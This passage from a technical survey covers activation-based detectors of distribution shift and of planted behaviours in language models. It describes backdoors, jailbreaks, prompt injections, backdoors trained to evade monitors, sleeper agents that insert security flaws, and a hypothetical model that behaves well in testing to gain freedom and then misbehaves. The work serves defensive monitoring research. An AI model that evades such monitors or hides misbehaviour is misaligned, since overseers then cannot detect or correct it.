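2. Run a two-sample test, which estimates how likely chance alone would be to make the two collections differ this much.
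3. If each number gets its own test, apply the Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons.

For single numbers they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. For every value $z$, it compares the share of each collection that is no greater than $z$, and its result is the largest difference:

$$Z = \sup_z |F_p(z) - F_q(z)|$$

Suppose a classifier gives four reference images probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 of showing a cat, and gives four new images 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. All four reference values are at most 0.4, but only one of the four new values is, so the proportions differ by 0.75 at that cutoff, and no other cutoff gives a larger difference. A difference of at least 0.75 would arise by chance about 23% of the time with four images in each collection, and about 2% of the time with eight.

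The alternative was maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares whole vectors. It uses a kernel, a function that gives two identical vectors a similarity of 1 and two distant ones a similarity near 0. Rabanser and colleagues used

$$k(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = e^{-\lVert \mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}\rVert^2/\sigma}$$

with $\sigma$ set to the median distance between images. The test averages the similarity over pairs of reference images, pairs of new images, and pairs with one of each:

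$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}')} + \overline{k(\mathbf{y},\mathbf{y}')} - 2\,\overline{k(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})}$$

If the average similarity is 0.6 within each collection but 0.5 between them, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.2. For two collections from the same source, the expected result is zero. To test whether 0.2 could be due to chance, researchers repeatedly split all the images into two random groups and count how often the result is at least 0.2.

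MMD can detect changes that separate KS tests can't. If two scores used to rise and fall together and now vary independently, the distribution of the vectors has changed, even if the distribution of each score hasn't. But MMD compares images in pairs, which takes a lot of computation. Two collections of 1,000 images contain about two million pairs, and Rabanser and colleagues ran MMD on no more than 1,000 new images.

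### What "Failing Loudly" compared

The images were handwritten digits and small photographs, each in ten classes. The reductions were:

- no reduction, which leaves the raw pixels
- PCA, keeping 32 components
- a sparse random projection, which mixes the pixels at random into 32 numbers
- an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to 32 numbers, both trained and untrained
- a label classifier, meaning a network that sorts the images into their ten classes, using either its ten class probabilities or only its top choice
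- a domain classifier, which trains on half the data to tell reference images from new ones and signals a shift if it beats guessing on the other half

Rabanser and colleagues added noise to the new images, rotated, moved and enlarged them, altered pixels to mislead the classifier, or removed images of one class. They also combined some of these changes. They applied most changes to 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images, and tested collections of 10 to 10,000 new images. Each test allowed a 5% false-alarm rate.

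Running a KS test on each of the label classifier's ten probabilities worked best, detecting 47% of shifts with 100 new images and 70% with 1,000. MMD worked best with the untrained autoencoder as the reduction, detecting 43% and 61%. PCA with KS tests detected 36% and 54%, the same as raw pixels. The domain classifier detected only 21% with 100 images, partly because half of them were used to train it.

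Rabanser and colleagues hadn't expected separate tests to match MMD after such a strict correction. But the correction is fairly mild for ten probabilities, lowering each test's threshold from 5% to 0.5%. For the 784 pixels of a digit, the threshold would be about 0.006%.

The averages conceal large differences between shifts. These are the detection rates for the winning combination:

| Shift | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
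|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one class left, with some images moved or rotated | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Strong noise | 17% | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| One class partly or wholly removed | 0% | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Weak noise | 0% | 3% | 10% | 10% |

A detected shift may be harmless. The tests detected a difference between the official training and test sets of the handwritten digits, which many researchers had treated as random samples of the same data. The difference was partly in how people had written the sixes, and it did not harm the classifier. To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues suggest having someone label the images that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new. If the label classifier gets many of these wrong, the shift is probably harmful.

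### What the outputs leave out

A network trained to recognise shapes should give the same answer for a large heart and a small one, so its outputs are a poor way to detect a change in size. Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Failing Conceptually*, using computer-generated drawings of simple shapes. When they changed the size or position of the shapes, tests on the classifier's top choice never detected the change, and tests on its probabilities detected it only in some cases, with large samples. PCA and random projection did better on changes of position, but failed to detect the removal of images of one class.

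Wijaya and colleagues replaced the classifier with a network that first predicts several labelled properties, or concepts, such as shape, size and position. They ran a test on each concept and ranked the results with a concept shift score:

$$\text{CSS}_i = \frac{t_i}{\sum_l t_l}$$

Here $t_i$ is the test statistic for concept $i$. If size has a statistic of 0.6 and four other concepts have 0.1 each, size scores 0.6. In the experiments, size scored highest when the shapes changed size, and the horizontal and vertical positions scored highest when the shapes moved. The scores therefore show an operator what changed. But they always add up to 1, so some concept will rank first even when nothing has shifted. The ranking is meaningful only after a test has found a shift. The method also requires labels for every concept, so, like a probe, it is weak at identifying changes that nobody labelled.

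*MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024), first released in 2023, looks further inside the network and needs no concept labels. It computes an activation graph for each image. For every connection between two layers, the graph records the activation at the start of the connection multiplied by the connection's weight, which is the amount that one neuron contributes to the next. The method averages these graphs over the training images of each class and measures a new image's distance from each class's average. KS tests then compare these distances between the two collections, as in *Failing Loudly*.

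With $x_i$ for the activation of neuron $i$, $\bar{x}_{c,i}$ for its average in class $c$ and $W_{ji}$ for the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, the squared distance works out as

$$\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x}_{c,i})^2 \sum_j W_{ji}^2$$

So the graph is equivalent to a simpler measure, the distance between the activations and their class average, with more weight on neurons that have strong outgoing connections. A deviation in a neuron with outgoing weights of 3 and 4 counts 25 times as much as the same deviation in a neuron with weights of 1 and 0. Like the diagonal covariance distance, this measure ignores correlations between neurons.

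Arnal and colleagues compared their distances with the class probabilities that had performed best in *Failing Loudly*. With 100 images, the distances detected an average of 41% of shifts across their datasets and shift types, while the probabilities detected 25%. With 1,000 images, the rates were 80% and 59%. The gap was widest for blurred digits. When half of 100 images were blurred at the strongest setting, the distances detected the shift 92% of the time, while the probabilities detected it 5% of the time.

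The gain depended on the layer. For pictures of clothing, distances from the last fully connected layer reached 45%, compared with 46% for the class probabilities, but distances from two layers earlier reached 54%. Using distances brought no gain when only the mix of classes changed, which the class probabilities already capture best.

### Checking the most recent inputs

When a deployed network receives a stream of inputs, comparing each new batch with a large reference collection can be slow. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, keep only a short summary of the reference collection and compare it with a window of the most recent inputs. They measure the network's confidence about each image by how strongly its output favours a few classes. From the reference images they derive ten confidence thresholds, such as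 the level that 40% of images exceed, and a lower limit on the share of images that should exceed each one. If only 25% of the images in a window exceed the 40% threshold, the window falls well short of the limit for that threshold. The detector raises an alarm when the average shortfall over all ten thresholds is too large to be chance.

In a simulation with a million reference images, a check took less than half a millisecond, compared with 95 seconds for KS tests. The KS tests went through the whole reference collection for every window. Sorting the collection once in advance would probably remove much of the difference.

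The thresholds also detected shifts accurately. The researchers used ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and altered some images or replaced them with unusual ones. For ResNet50, a widely used network, the thresholds had an AUROC of 0.78 with windows of 10 images and 0.95 with windows of 50, compared with 0.61 and 0.87 for KS tests on the class probabilities. With 1,000 images, both methods were nearly perfect. But the threshold method measures only drops in confidence, so it could miss a shift that makes the network wrong more often while leaving it just as confident.

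Bar-Shalom and colleagues also ran tests on the last hidden layer, which did better than confidence thresholds on some shifts and worse on others. For photographs of unfamiliar objects, MMD on hidden activations had an AUROC of 0.96 with 10 images, while the thresholds had 0.61. For photographs zoomed out slightly, tests on hidden activations did no better than guessing even with 1,000 images, while the thresholds were nearly perfect. An operator who doesn't know what kind of shift to expect therefore has a reason to monitor both hidden activations and confidence.

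### One input or a batch

Suppose a monitor produces a score that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 on normal images, and a slightly dirty lens raises every image's score by 0.25. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a monitor that judges single images will flag only about 8% of the affected ones. The average of 100 scores fluctuates a tenth as much as a single score, so a test on that average detects the dirty lens about 80% of the time at the same false-alarm rate.

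As with layer scores, testing the average works less well than checking each score when the change is concentrated. If the lens is clean and one of 1,000 images has a score 6 standard deviations too high, a test on the average detects the change about 7% of the time. A monitor that flags any single score more than 4 standard deviations above the mean detects that image about 98% of the time and flags about 3 in 100,000 normal images.

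*Failing Loudly* shows the same weakness in batch tests. With 100 new images, the best-performing combination detected 64% of shifts that affected every image but only 25% of those that affected one image in ten. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a detector of single outliers may suit such cases better. A batch test also can't identify which image caused the alarm, and it can't run until the batch is full.

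Averaging the scores of individual images doesn't always give a good batch test. Bar-Shalom and colleagues averaged the probability the network gave its top choice. For windows of 1,000 photographs of unfamiliar objects, this average had an AUROC of 0.42 with ResNet50, worse than guessing, although the ten thresholds separated the same kind of window almost perfectly. In a window they plotted, the share of confident images was normal at the 90% threshold and furthest below normal near the 40% threshold. An average can miss such a change if a rise in some images' confidence offsets a fall in others'.

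The reported sample sizes also assume that the images are independent. Consecutive frames from a car's camera are nearly identical, so 1,000 of them may carry no more information than a few dozen separate photographs. A test that assumes independence can raise an alarm just because the car has spent half a minute behind the same lorry. Rabanser and colleagues left this problem to future work, and it also applies to successive tokens in a conversation.

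## Experiments with planted behaviours in language models

In the image experiments, researchers changed the pictures and checked whether the activations changed. With a language model, the more worrying case is an ordinary-looking input that the model processes in an unusual way.

### Flagging unusual reasons

In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed a way to look for such cases. His example is a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. A machine-learning system predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour, and the owner wants to know whether the diamond will still be there. The owner can't tell from the predicted pictures, because they would also show a diamond if the system predicted that a thief would tamper with the cameras or leave a fake.

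Christiano's idea, which researchers call mechanistic anomaly detection, was to start from a set of cases trusted to be free of tampering and find an explanation for why the predicted pictures show the diamond in those cases. Each new case is then tested to see whether the same explanation still accounts for the prediction. If it doesn't, the system has predicted the diamond for a different reason, and someone should investigate. Nobody has to understand the explanation, as long as a computer can test whether it still applies.

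A mechanistic anomaly is an unusual computation inside a model, which can happen even when the input is completely ordinary. *MAD Agenda*, a set of research notes, gives the example of a model that rolls a billion-sided die and does something catastrophic if it lands on 1.

A "reason" is hard to define precisely. ARC hopes to define it mathematically, and Filan (2023) interviewed Christiano's collaborator Mark Xu about that work and about how anomalies relate to bad behaviour. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, a post written mostly by Erik Jenner, argues for running experiments without waiting for a definition. These experiments use something measurable in place of the reason, usually the pattern of activations.

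To score a detector, researchers need cases where they know the model's reasons were unusual. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that nobody can reliably obtain models that reason abnormally or deceptively without being deliberately trained to. Researchers therefore train an unusual behaviour into a model.

### Alice and Bob

Johnston and colleagues tested detectors on "quirky" language models, whose planted behaviour is milder than a typical backdoor. They adapted sets of questions on arithmetic, geography, science and other subjects, and put a character's name in each prompt. The models learned to answer correctly when the name was Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it was Bob. In the addition questions, for example, the faulty rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. The team trained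 separate copies of two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on each set of questions.

The trusted set contained only Alice questions from the easiest quarter. The test set contained both Alice and Bob questions from the hardest quarter. This imitates a situation where a supervisor can check a model's work on easy questions but has to rely on the model for hard ones. It also makes detection harder, because the normal test questions differ in difficulty from the trusted ones.

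In the original version of these datasets, every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed just by responding to the absence of that name. Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with sixteen for each role, and used different names in the trusted and test sets. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, detection then got worse or stayed the same on all but one set of questions. It got much worse on some, so the names had probably helped the detectors considerably.

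Besides residual-stream activations, the team measured attribution, an estimate of how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if an attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention block) produced its average output instead. They also measured how easily changes inside the network could cause errors in a probe trained to predict the model's answers. Two methods did not compare activations with the trusted set. One used a probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, and the other measured how much the model's answer changed when a reworded prompt suggested a different one.

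They turned most of these measurements into scores with the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, which is high when an input lies in a sparser region than its nearest trusted neighbours do. Both methods need only the trusted set. They also tried scores that use the whole test collection, without labels, and quantum entropy was the best of these.

### How the quantum entropy score works

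The calculation first rescales the activations so that trusted examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. If the test collection has a much larger variance in some direction, a group of unusual inputs may be responsible. The score combines the Mahalanobis distance with the distance along the direction where the test collection varies most.

Suppose there are 4,096 directions, and half the test inputs are Bob questions that lie 4 standard deviations from the Alice questions along one direction. This adds 16 to a Bob question's squared Mahalanobis distance on average, which is hardly noticeable because the squared distance has a standard deviation of about 90 for normal inputs. But the variance of the test inputs along the affected direction rises from 1 to 5. With enough test inputs, this direction stands out from the others, and a score along it separates the two groups well.

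If only one test input in a thousand were a Bob question, the variance would rise to just 1.016, too little to stand out. Bob questions were common in these experiments, so the results for quantum entropy apply best to an operator searching a collection with many abnormal cases. They provide little evidence about whether it would catch a behaviour the first time it happens.

### Results on the quirky models

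The table gives the average AUROC over the sets of questions. A dash marks a combination without a reported average.

| Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy on activations | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Local outlier factor on activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor on attribution | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Misconception probe | 0.642 | – |
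| Rewording the prompt | 0.506 | – |

The detectors did much better on arithmetic than on the other subjects. Their average AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.97 on every arithmetic set for both models. On Llama, their average on the five other sets was between 0.42 and 0.53, which is about chance. For three of those five, Llama hadn't learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on the test questions, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so for city populations and text sentiment, but the detectors still averaged only 0.494 and 0.528 on those sets.

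Mistral averaged 0.488 on sentiment, even though the planted behaviour was strong there. It averaged 0.524 on the science questions, but that test was flawed. The correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so the normal test questions also differed greatly from the trusted ones.

The opposite happened with modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Mistral barely learned Bob's rule, yet the detectors averaged 0.878. They were probably responding to something other than the behaviour, perhaps the kind of name in the prompt. The results on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer are also hard to interpret. For Mistral, quantum entropy had an AUROC of 0.926 on those questions, compared with 0.964 where the answers differed. A detector that responds to unusual reasons for an answer should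 flag Bob in both cases, but so would one that responds to names.

### What predicted success

Johnston and colleagues could largely explain where detection worked by how far apart the Alice and Bob activations were. They measured this separation as

$$S = \frac{\lVert \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{Alice}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where the two $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ are the average activation vectors for Alice and Bob questions at one layer. $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of all the questions together, added up over every activation. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

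A simplified case shows why the limits might lie there. Suppose that within each group 4,096 activations vary independently and by equal amounts. A separation of 0.01 then puts the two averages about 6.4 standard deviations apart, and a probe trained on labelled examples of both groups could tell them apart almost perfectly. The Mahalanobis distance adds up the variation in all 4,096 directions instead of measuring only the one that separates the groups, so its AUROC would be only about 0.63. At a separation of 0.1, its AUROC would be above 0.99. Real activations are neither independent nor equally variable, but the calculation shows that a detector can fail even when the activations contain the information needed to tell the groups apart.

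An operator can't calculate $S$ in advance, because the formula requires examples of the abnormal behaviour. EleutherAI, the research group behind the experiments, looked for a substitute that doesn't need them. The best candidate was the variance of the model's outputs, but it accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in separation.

More elaborate descriptions of the activations did not help either. EleutherAI tried a sparse autoencoder (SAE), counting how many of its features were active on a test input but had never been active on the trusted set. It also tried a normalising flow, a network that reversibly transforms activations into quantities with a simpler distribution. On Llama, both methods averaged 0.737, compared with 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. EleutherAI had trained the SAE and the flow on the original Llama, before planting the behaviours,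 so they may have been poorly suited to Bob's rule. But the SAE detector's results had a correlation of 0.99 with those of the distance on raw activations, which suggests that both methods detected much the same distinction.

Attribution was less redundant, as its results had a correlation of only 0.60 with those of the Mahalanobis distance. On Llama's sentiment questions, the probe-based version did much better than any method using activations, but simply combining attribution with activations didn't improve the average. EleutherAI's *mad research update* describes a separate test of detecting pictures altered to fool image classifiers. Activation-based detectors failed on classifiers that were robust to such alterations, and attribution did slightly better than chance.

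EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging. Llama was less quirky than Mistral, but it was still clearly quirky on some of the subjects where detection failed. These methods may therefore not reliably detect a model developing a behaviour that matters in practice. The group decided to deprioritise the work unless it found a significantly new approach.

### Layerwise convergence fingerprinting, step by step

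A year later, Min and colleagues reported much better results with layerwise convergence fingerprinting. Their monitor reads activations once, after the model has processed the prompt and before it produces any of its answer. It works as follows:

1. Record the residual stream at the prompt's last token after each layer.
2. Subtract each layer's vector from the next one: $\boldsymbol{\delta}_\ell = \mathbf{h}_{\ell+1} - \mathbf{h}_\ell$.
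3. Compare each difference with its average $\boldsymbol{\mu}_\ell$ and standard deviations $\boldsymbol{\sigma}_\ell$ on 200 clean examples. This gives one score per layer:

$$s_\ell = \left\lVert \frac{\boldsymbol{\delta}_\ell - \boldsymbol{\mu}_\ell}{\boldsymbol{\sigma}_\ell} \right\rVert$$

4. Convert each layer's score to a z-score, so that layers with large typical scores don't dominate.
5. Combine the z-scores into one Mahalanobis distance $D$, using shrinkage to estimate how the layers vary together.
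6. If $D$ is above the threshold, withhold the model's answer and return a safe standard message.

The subtraction leaves only what a single layer's attention and MLP blocks added to the residual stream. Min and colleagues expected these contributions to follow a regular pattern on ordinary prompts and depart from it when something redirects the model. Of the 16 signals they compared on Llama-3-8B, the differences between layers best separated normal from abnormal inputs.

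Min and colleagues also use the 200 clean examples to set the threshold. An example looks too typical when it is scored with a covariance matrix it helped to fit, so they leave out one example at a time, recompute the shrunk covariance matrix from the other 199, and use that matrix to score the omitted example. The threshold is the value that 10% of these scores exceed.

The actual false-positive rates were higher than the 10% target, averaging between 12.5% and 15.7% in the backdoor tests. Min and colleagues attribute this to random variation in a sample of only 200. But only two of their 56 backdoored models had a rate below 10%, so there may also be a consistent bias. It could arise because the omitted example still contributes to the averages and standard deviations in steps 3 and 4. An operator who asks for a 10% rate should expect a higher one, and even 10% would be a heavy burden on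 a busy service.

### What the fingerprints detected

Min and colleagues tested backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injections on four models. The backdoors made a model refuse harmless requests or respond with negative sentiment when a trigger was present. The triggers ranged from particular words to a particular style of writing. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training, and prompt injections are instructions hidden in material the model has to process, such as an email. The researchers tested these two threats on the original models, without backdoors.

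| Result | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor attacks that still succeeded | 4.2% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| False positives, backdoor tests | 12.5% | 15.2% | 14.8% | 15.7% |
| Jailbreaks with computer-generated text, detected | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Jailbreaks with mild role-play, detected | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| False positives, jailbreak tests | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |
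| Text injections, detected | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Code injections in programming questions, detected | 43% | 88% | 91% | 100% |

Without the monitor, an average of at least 97% of the backdoor attacks succeeded. The monitor detected between 92% and 100% of jailbreaks that used a more explicit form of role-play.

The backdoor averages leave out one version of Llama-3-8B and one of Qwen2.5-14B. On each, about 77% of attacks still succeeded. These are the two models that also misbehaved without the trigger, so the clean examples couldn't provide a healthy reference. Including them raises the average attack success rate to 9.4% for Llama and 6.8% for Qwen2.5-14B. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring how well the method detects a dormant backdoor, but the higher averages are more realistic for an operator who has just downloaded a model and may not know whether any backdoor in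 it is dormant.

Min and colleagues ran a control for the jailbreak tests, using harmful requests without any jailbreak attached. The monitor flagged 27% of these on Llama-3-8B, 65% on Qwen2.5-7B and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B. On the largest model, the subject of the request could explain nearly all the detections. The clean examples were ordinary instructions, and a harmful request differs from those even if the model correctly refuses it. An operator might want such requests flagged, but an alarm on one isn't evidence that a jailbreak has worked. On Llama, the gap between 27% and the jailbreak detection rates suggests that the adversarial wording mattered more there. Testing harmless requests with the same strange wording would show whether the monitor responds to the wording itself or to its effect on the model.

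The text injections are a better-controlled comparison because each test prompt had a matching version without the injection. Length didn't explain the higher scores either. But the monitor needed clean examples of the same kind of task. A reference set of general instructions did not work for emails or programming questions, so a monitor for an assistant that handles many kinds of work would need a trusted reference set that covers them all.

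Jailbreaks mostly caused their largest deviations in early layers, and injections in middle ones. Backdoors tended to cause theirs in late layers, though the best layer for detecting them varied between models. On Gemma-2-9B, monitoring only the third-from-last layer worked slightly better than monitoring all layers, with attack success rates of 0.1% and 0.7% respectively. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, 14.2% of attacks succeeded when only that layer was monitored, compared with 0.9% when all layers were. An operator who doesn't know where a change will appear therefore has good reason to monitor all layers, despite the slightly higher false-positive rate.

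### Behaviours trained to avoid detection

Someone who plants a backdoor may also train the model to keep its activations looking normal. Min and colleagues tested this with three kinds of trigger on Llama-3-8B by adding a penalty for high fingerprint scores during training. Under a mild penalty, the monitor still caught every attack. Under the strongest penalty, 76.5% of attacks with one kind of trigger succeeded, compared with 16.5% and 4% for the other two. Monitoring every layer made evasion harder but didn't prevent it.

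In *SafetyNet*, Chaudhary and Barez (2025) trained backdoored versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B to make their activity on harmful and normal inputs look alike. Some of the difference then moved to a form that another detector could pick up. They therefore combined detectors that respond to different kinds of structure, using the Mahalanobis distance, principal component analysis (PCA) and two kinds of autoencoder, all fitted to normal examples only. If an autoencoder reconstructs an input's activations badly, the input may be abnormal.

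They report 96% accuracy at detecting harmful cases, but this is the share of backdoored inputs that the system caught, so it doesn't reflect false alarms. They monitored activations at layer 9 because their analysis had shown it to be particularly informative about backdoors. An operator facing an unknown behaviour wouldn't have such an analysis to help them choose a layer.

### Changing the weights instead of reading activations

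Keenan and colleagues tried to avoid the problem with functional attribution, a method that doesn't use activations. It tests whether a new input depends on the same weights as the trusted examples. The method makes a long series of small random changes to the model's weights, keeping them close to their original values. After each change, it measures the loss on every trusted example and on the new input. The loss is higher when the changed model gives less probability to a particular answer. For the new input, that answer is the one the original model gave, so the correct answer doesn't need to be known.

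Suppose four changed versions of the model have losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 on a trusted example. On a new input, the losses are 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7. They rise and fall together, with a correlation of 1, which suggests that the two inputs rely on the same parts of the model. If the losses on another input are 0.5, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, the correlation with the trusted example is 0, and the model may be handling that input by a different mechanism. The basic score is the average correlation with all the trusted examples:

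$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{Corr}_{\mathbf{w}}\big(\ell(z_i;\mathbf{w}),\ \ell(x,\hat{y};\mathbf{w})\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ stands for the changed weights, $z_i$ is a trusted example, $\ell$ is the loss, and $\hat{y}$ is the original model's answer to the new input $x$. A low score signals an anomaly.

Keenan and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of why this should work. A hidden mechanism must not damage the model's normal performance, or ordinary testing would reveal it. It should therefore depend mostly on combinations of weights that can change with little effect on normal inputs. In a network of about 12,500 weights, clean images were most sensitive to the same directions in weight space that mattered most for normal performance. The top 208 of these directions accounted for 90% of the sensitivity of clean images, while reaching 90% for backdoored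 images took 1,605. The mathematics assumes a simpler network than real ones, and the researchers present it as intuition.

They compared functional attribution with four activation-based detectors. Each planted backdoor made the model reply with a hostile sentence. The trigger was either a fixed phrase or a biography in the prompt showing that the user was a software engineer. These are the AUROCs at the end of training:

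| Trigger and model | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed phrase, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's occupation, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed phrase, trained to look normal, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The result for the user's occupation is the most impressive, because the Mahalanobis distance did little better than guessing even though the backdoor worked on 97% of the inputs meant to trigger it. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had trained that model to evade a Mahalanobis detector. It doesn't show whether a model could learn to evade functional attribution.

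Functional attribution was also tested on quirky arithmetic models, where it separated Alice from Bob perfectly. But the trusted and test questions were equally difficult, and the version used could compare the test inputs with one another. Some activation-based detectors had also already reached an AUROC of 1 on arithmetic. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether functional attribution would succeed on city populations or sentiment, where the other detectors failed on Llama.

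Functional attribution is also slow. It took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, while the activation-based detectors took about a tenth of a second on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation monitor first and applying functional attribution only to the inputs it flags. This would reduce false alarms, but it couldn't recover anything the first monitor missed.

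### Why the results differ

EleutherAI reported AUROCs, while Min and colleagues reported the percentage of attacks that succeeded at a fixed threshold, but this difference in measures doesn't explain the difference in results. If normal and abnormal scores follow bell curves of equal width, the average Mahalanobis AUROCs of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama correspond to catching about 59% and 45% of Bob questions at a false-positive rate of 15%. With fingerprinting, at similar false-positive rates and leaving out the two unhealthy models, only 0.7% to 4.2% of backdoor attacks succeeded.

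Part of the gap may come from the design of the monitor, because fingerprinting measures the change between layers and uses correlations between layer scores. But Keenan and colleagues' results suggest that the planted behaviour matters more. They used the same ordinary Mahalanobis detector on Gemma to test two triggers for the same hostile reply. The AUROC was 0.943 when the trigger was a fixed phrase and 0.554 when the model had to infer the trigger from a biography.

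The triggers and behaviours in the fingerprinting tests were easier to notice than those in the quirky models. Inserting a word into a prompt, or rewriting the prompt in another style, makes the input unusual before the model responds. The resulting change in behaviour was also large, such as refusing a harmless request. In the quirky models, Alice and Bob prompts differed only in the name, and the planted rule at most changed one short answer into another.

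The normal inputs also differed. Min and colleagues matched their clean examples to the task, and their monitor didn't work on emails or programming questions when they used a general set instead. EleutherAI deliberately used harder questions and new names in its test set, so a normal input could look unusual for reasons unrelated to Bob. Running fingerprinting on the quirky models would show how much of the gap is due to the method. Until someone does, fingerprinting's low attack success rates are best read as applying to conspicuous changes on familiar kinds of input.

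### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

A planted backdoor resembles a fault that appears only in rare circumstances, because the model behaves normally on most inputs and ordinary testing may never include the condition that triggers the fault. If a detector can't find a planted behaviour, that is a reason to doubt that it would find an equally subtle natural one, but it is harder to draw conclusions from a success.

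Researchers usually plant a behaviour with a short period of concentrated training, often until it appears almost every time, which may make it easier to detect. Keenan and colleagues measured how the amount of training affects detection. The Mahalanobis distance distinguished the fixed-phrase backdoor on Gemma from normal processing with an AUROC of 0.779 after 1,024 training examples and 0.943 after 4,096. They scored only the inputs on which the model behaved as intended, so the increase wasn't simply due to the backdoor working more often. A natural behaviour that training only weakly encouraged might be harder to detect, like the backdoor after 1,024 examples.

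A natural fault might also share its mechanism with useful behaviour. Johnston and colleagues mention sycophancy, chat assistants' tendency to flatter or agree with users, which training can reinforce without the supervisors realising. Sycophancy may depend on the same weights that make an assistant polite, so the argument that a hidden mechanism is separate from normal ones may not apply. The trusted set is also likely to contain sycophancy, so a detector would learn to treat it as normal.

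A detector that tolerates new situations as long as the underlying reason is familiar might miss deliberate deception. Suppose a model behaves well during testing only because it expects to gain more freedom that way, then misuses that freedom once it has it. Its motive would be the same in both situations, so the detector would catch the change only if it treated the decision to misbehave as a new reason. The experiments with quirky models and backdoors do not test whether a detector can do this.

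## Experiments with labelled examples: trained probes

Most of the detectors in the planted-behaviour experiments worked without examples of the planted behaviour. A researcher who has labelled examples can train a probe instead. A linear probe measures activations along one direction, chosen to separate the labelled groups, and ignores variation in every other direction.

### Building a linear probe

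There are four steps:

1. Run texts with each label, such as "threatening" and "harmless", through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer.
2. Find a direction that separates the two groups.
3. Combine the scores of a text's tokens into one score.
4. Set a threshold using fresh texts, for instance the score that only 1% of harmless texts exceed.

The simplest way to find a direction is the difference of means. It subtracts the average activation vector of the harmless texts from that of the threatening ones, and scores a new vector $\mathbf{x}$ by how far it lies along the result:

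$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{threat}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \text{score}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$$

Suppose a layer has only two activations. Three harmless texts give (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6), and three threatening ones give (3, 2), (5, 4) and (7, 6). The averages are (3, 4) and (5, 4), so the difference is (2, 0) and the probe uses only the first activation. That activation is 1, 3 or 5 for harmless texts and 3, 5 or 7 for threatening ones. The groups overlap, and the AUROC is 0.78.

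Logistic regression does better here. It turns the score into a probability,

$$p(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)}}$$

and adjusts the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. With weights of 1 and −1 and $b = 0$, every harmless text scores −1 and every threatening text scores +1, which gives probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. The second number has the same average in both groups, but subtracting it removes the variation that the two numbers share.

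Doubling the weights moves the probabilities to 0.12 and 0.88, and larger weights would fit the labels even better. Researchers therefore add a penalty for large weights. This penalty matters even more when a layer has thousands of activations. With 4,096 activations and 200 examples, some set of weights will nearly always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers have to test the probe on new texts to find out whether it has learned anything.

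The best method for the third step depends on where in a text the evidence is likely to appear. If four tokens score 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.3, the maximum is 0.9 and the last score is 0.1. As with scores from several layers, an average suits evidence spread throughout the text, and a maximum suits evidence in one place. An attention probe learns from the labelled examples how much weight to give each token.

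### Sleeper agents

In 2024 Anthropic tried difference-of-means probes on "sleeper agents", models it had deliberately trained to misbehave when given a cue. The main model, comparable to Anthropic's Claude 2, wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

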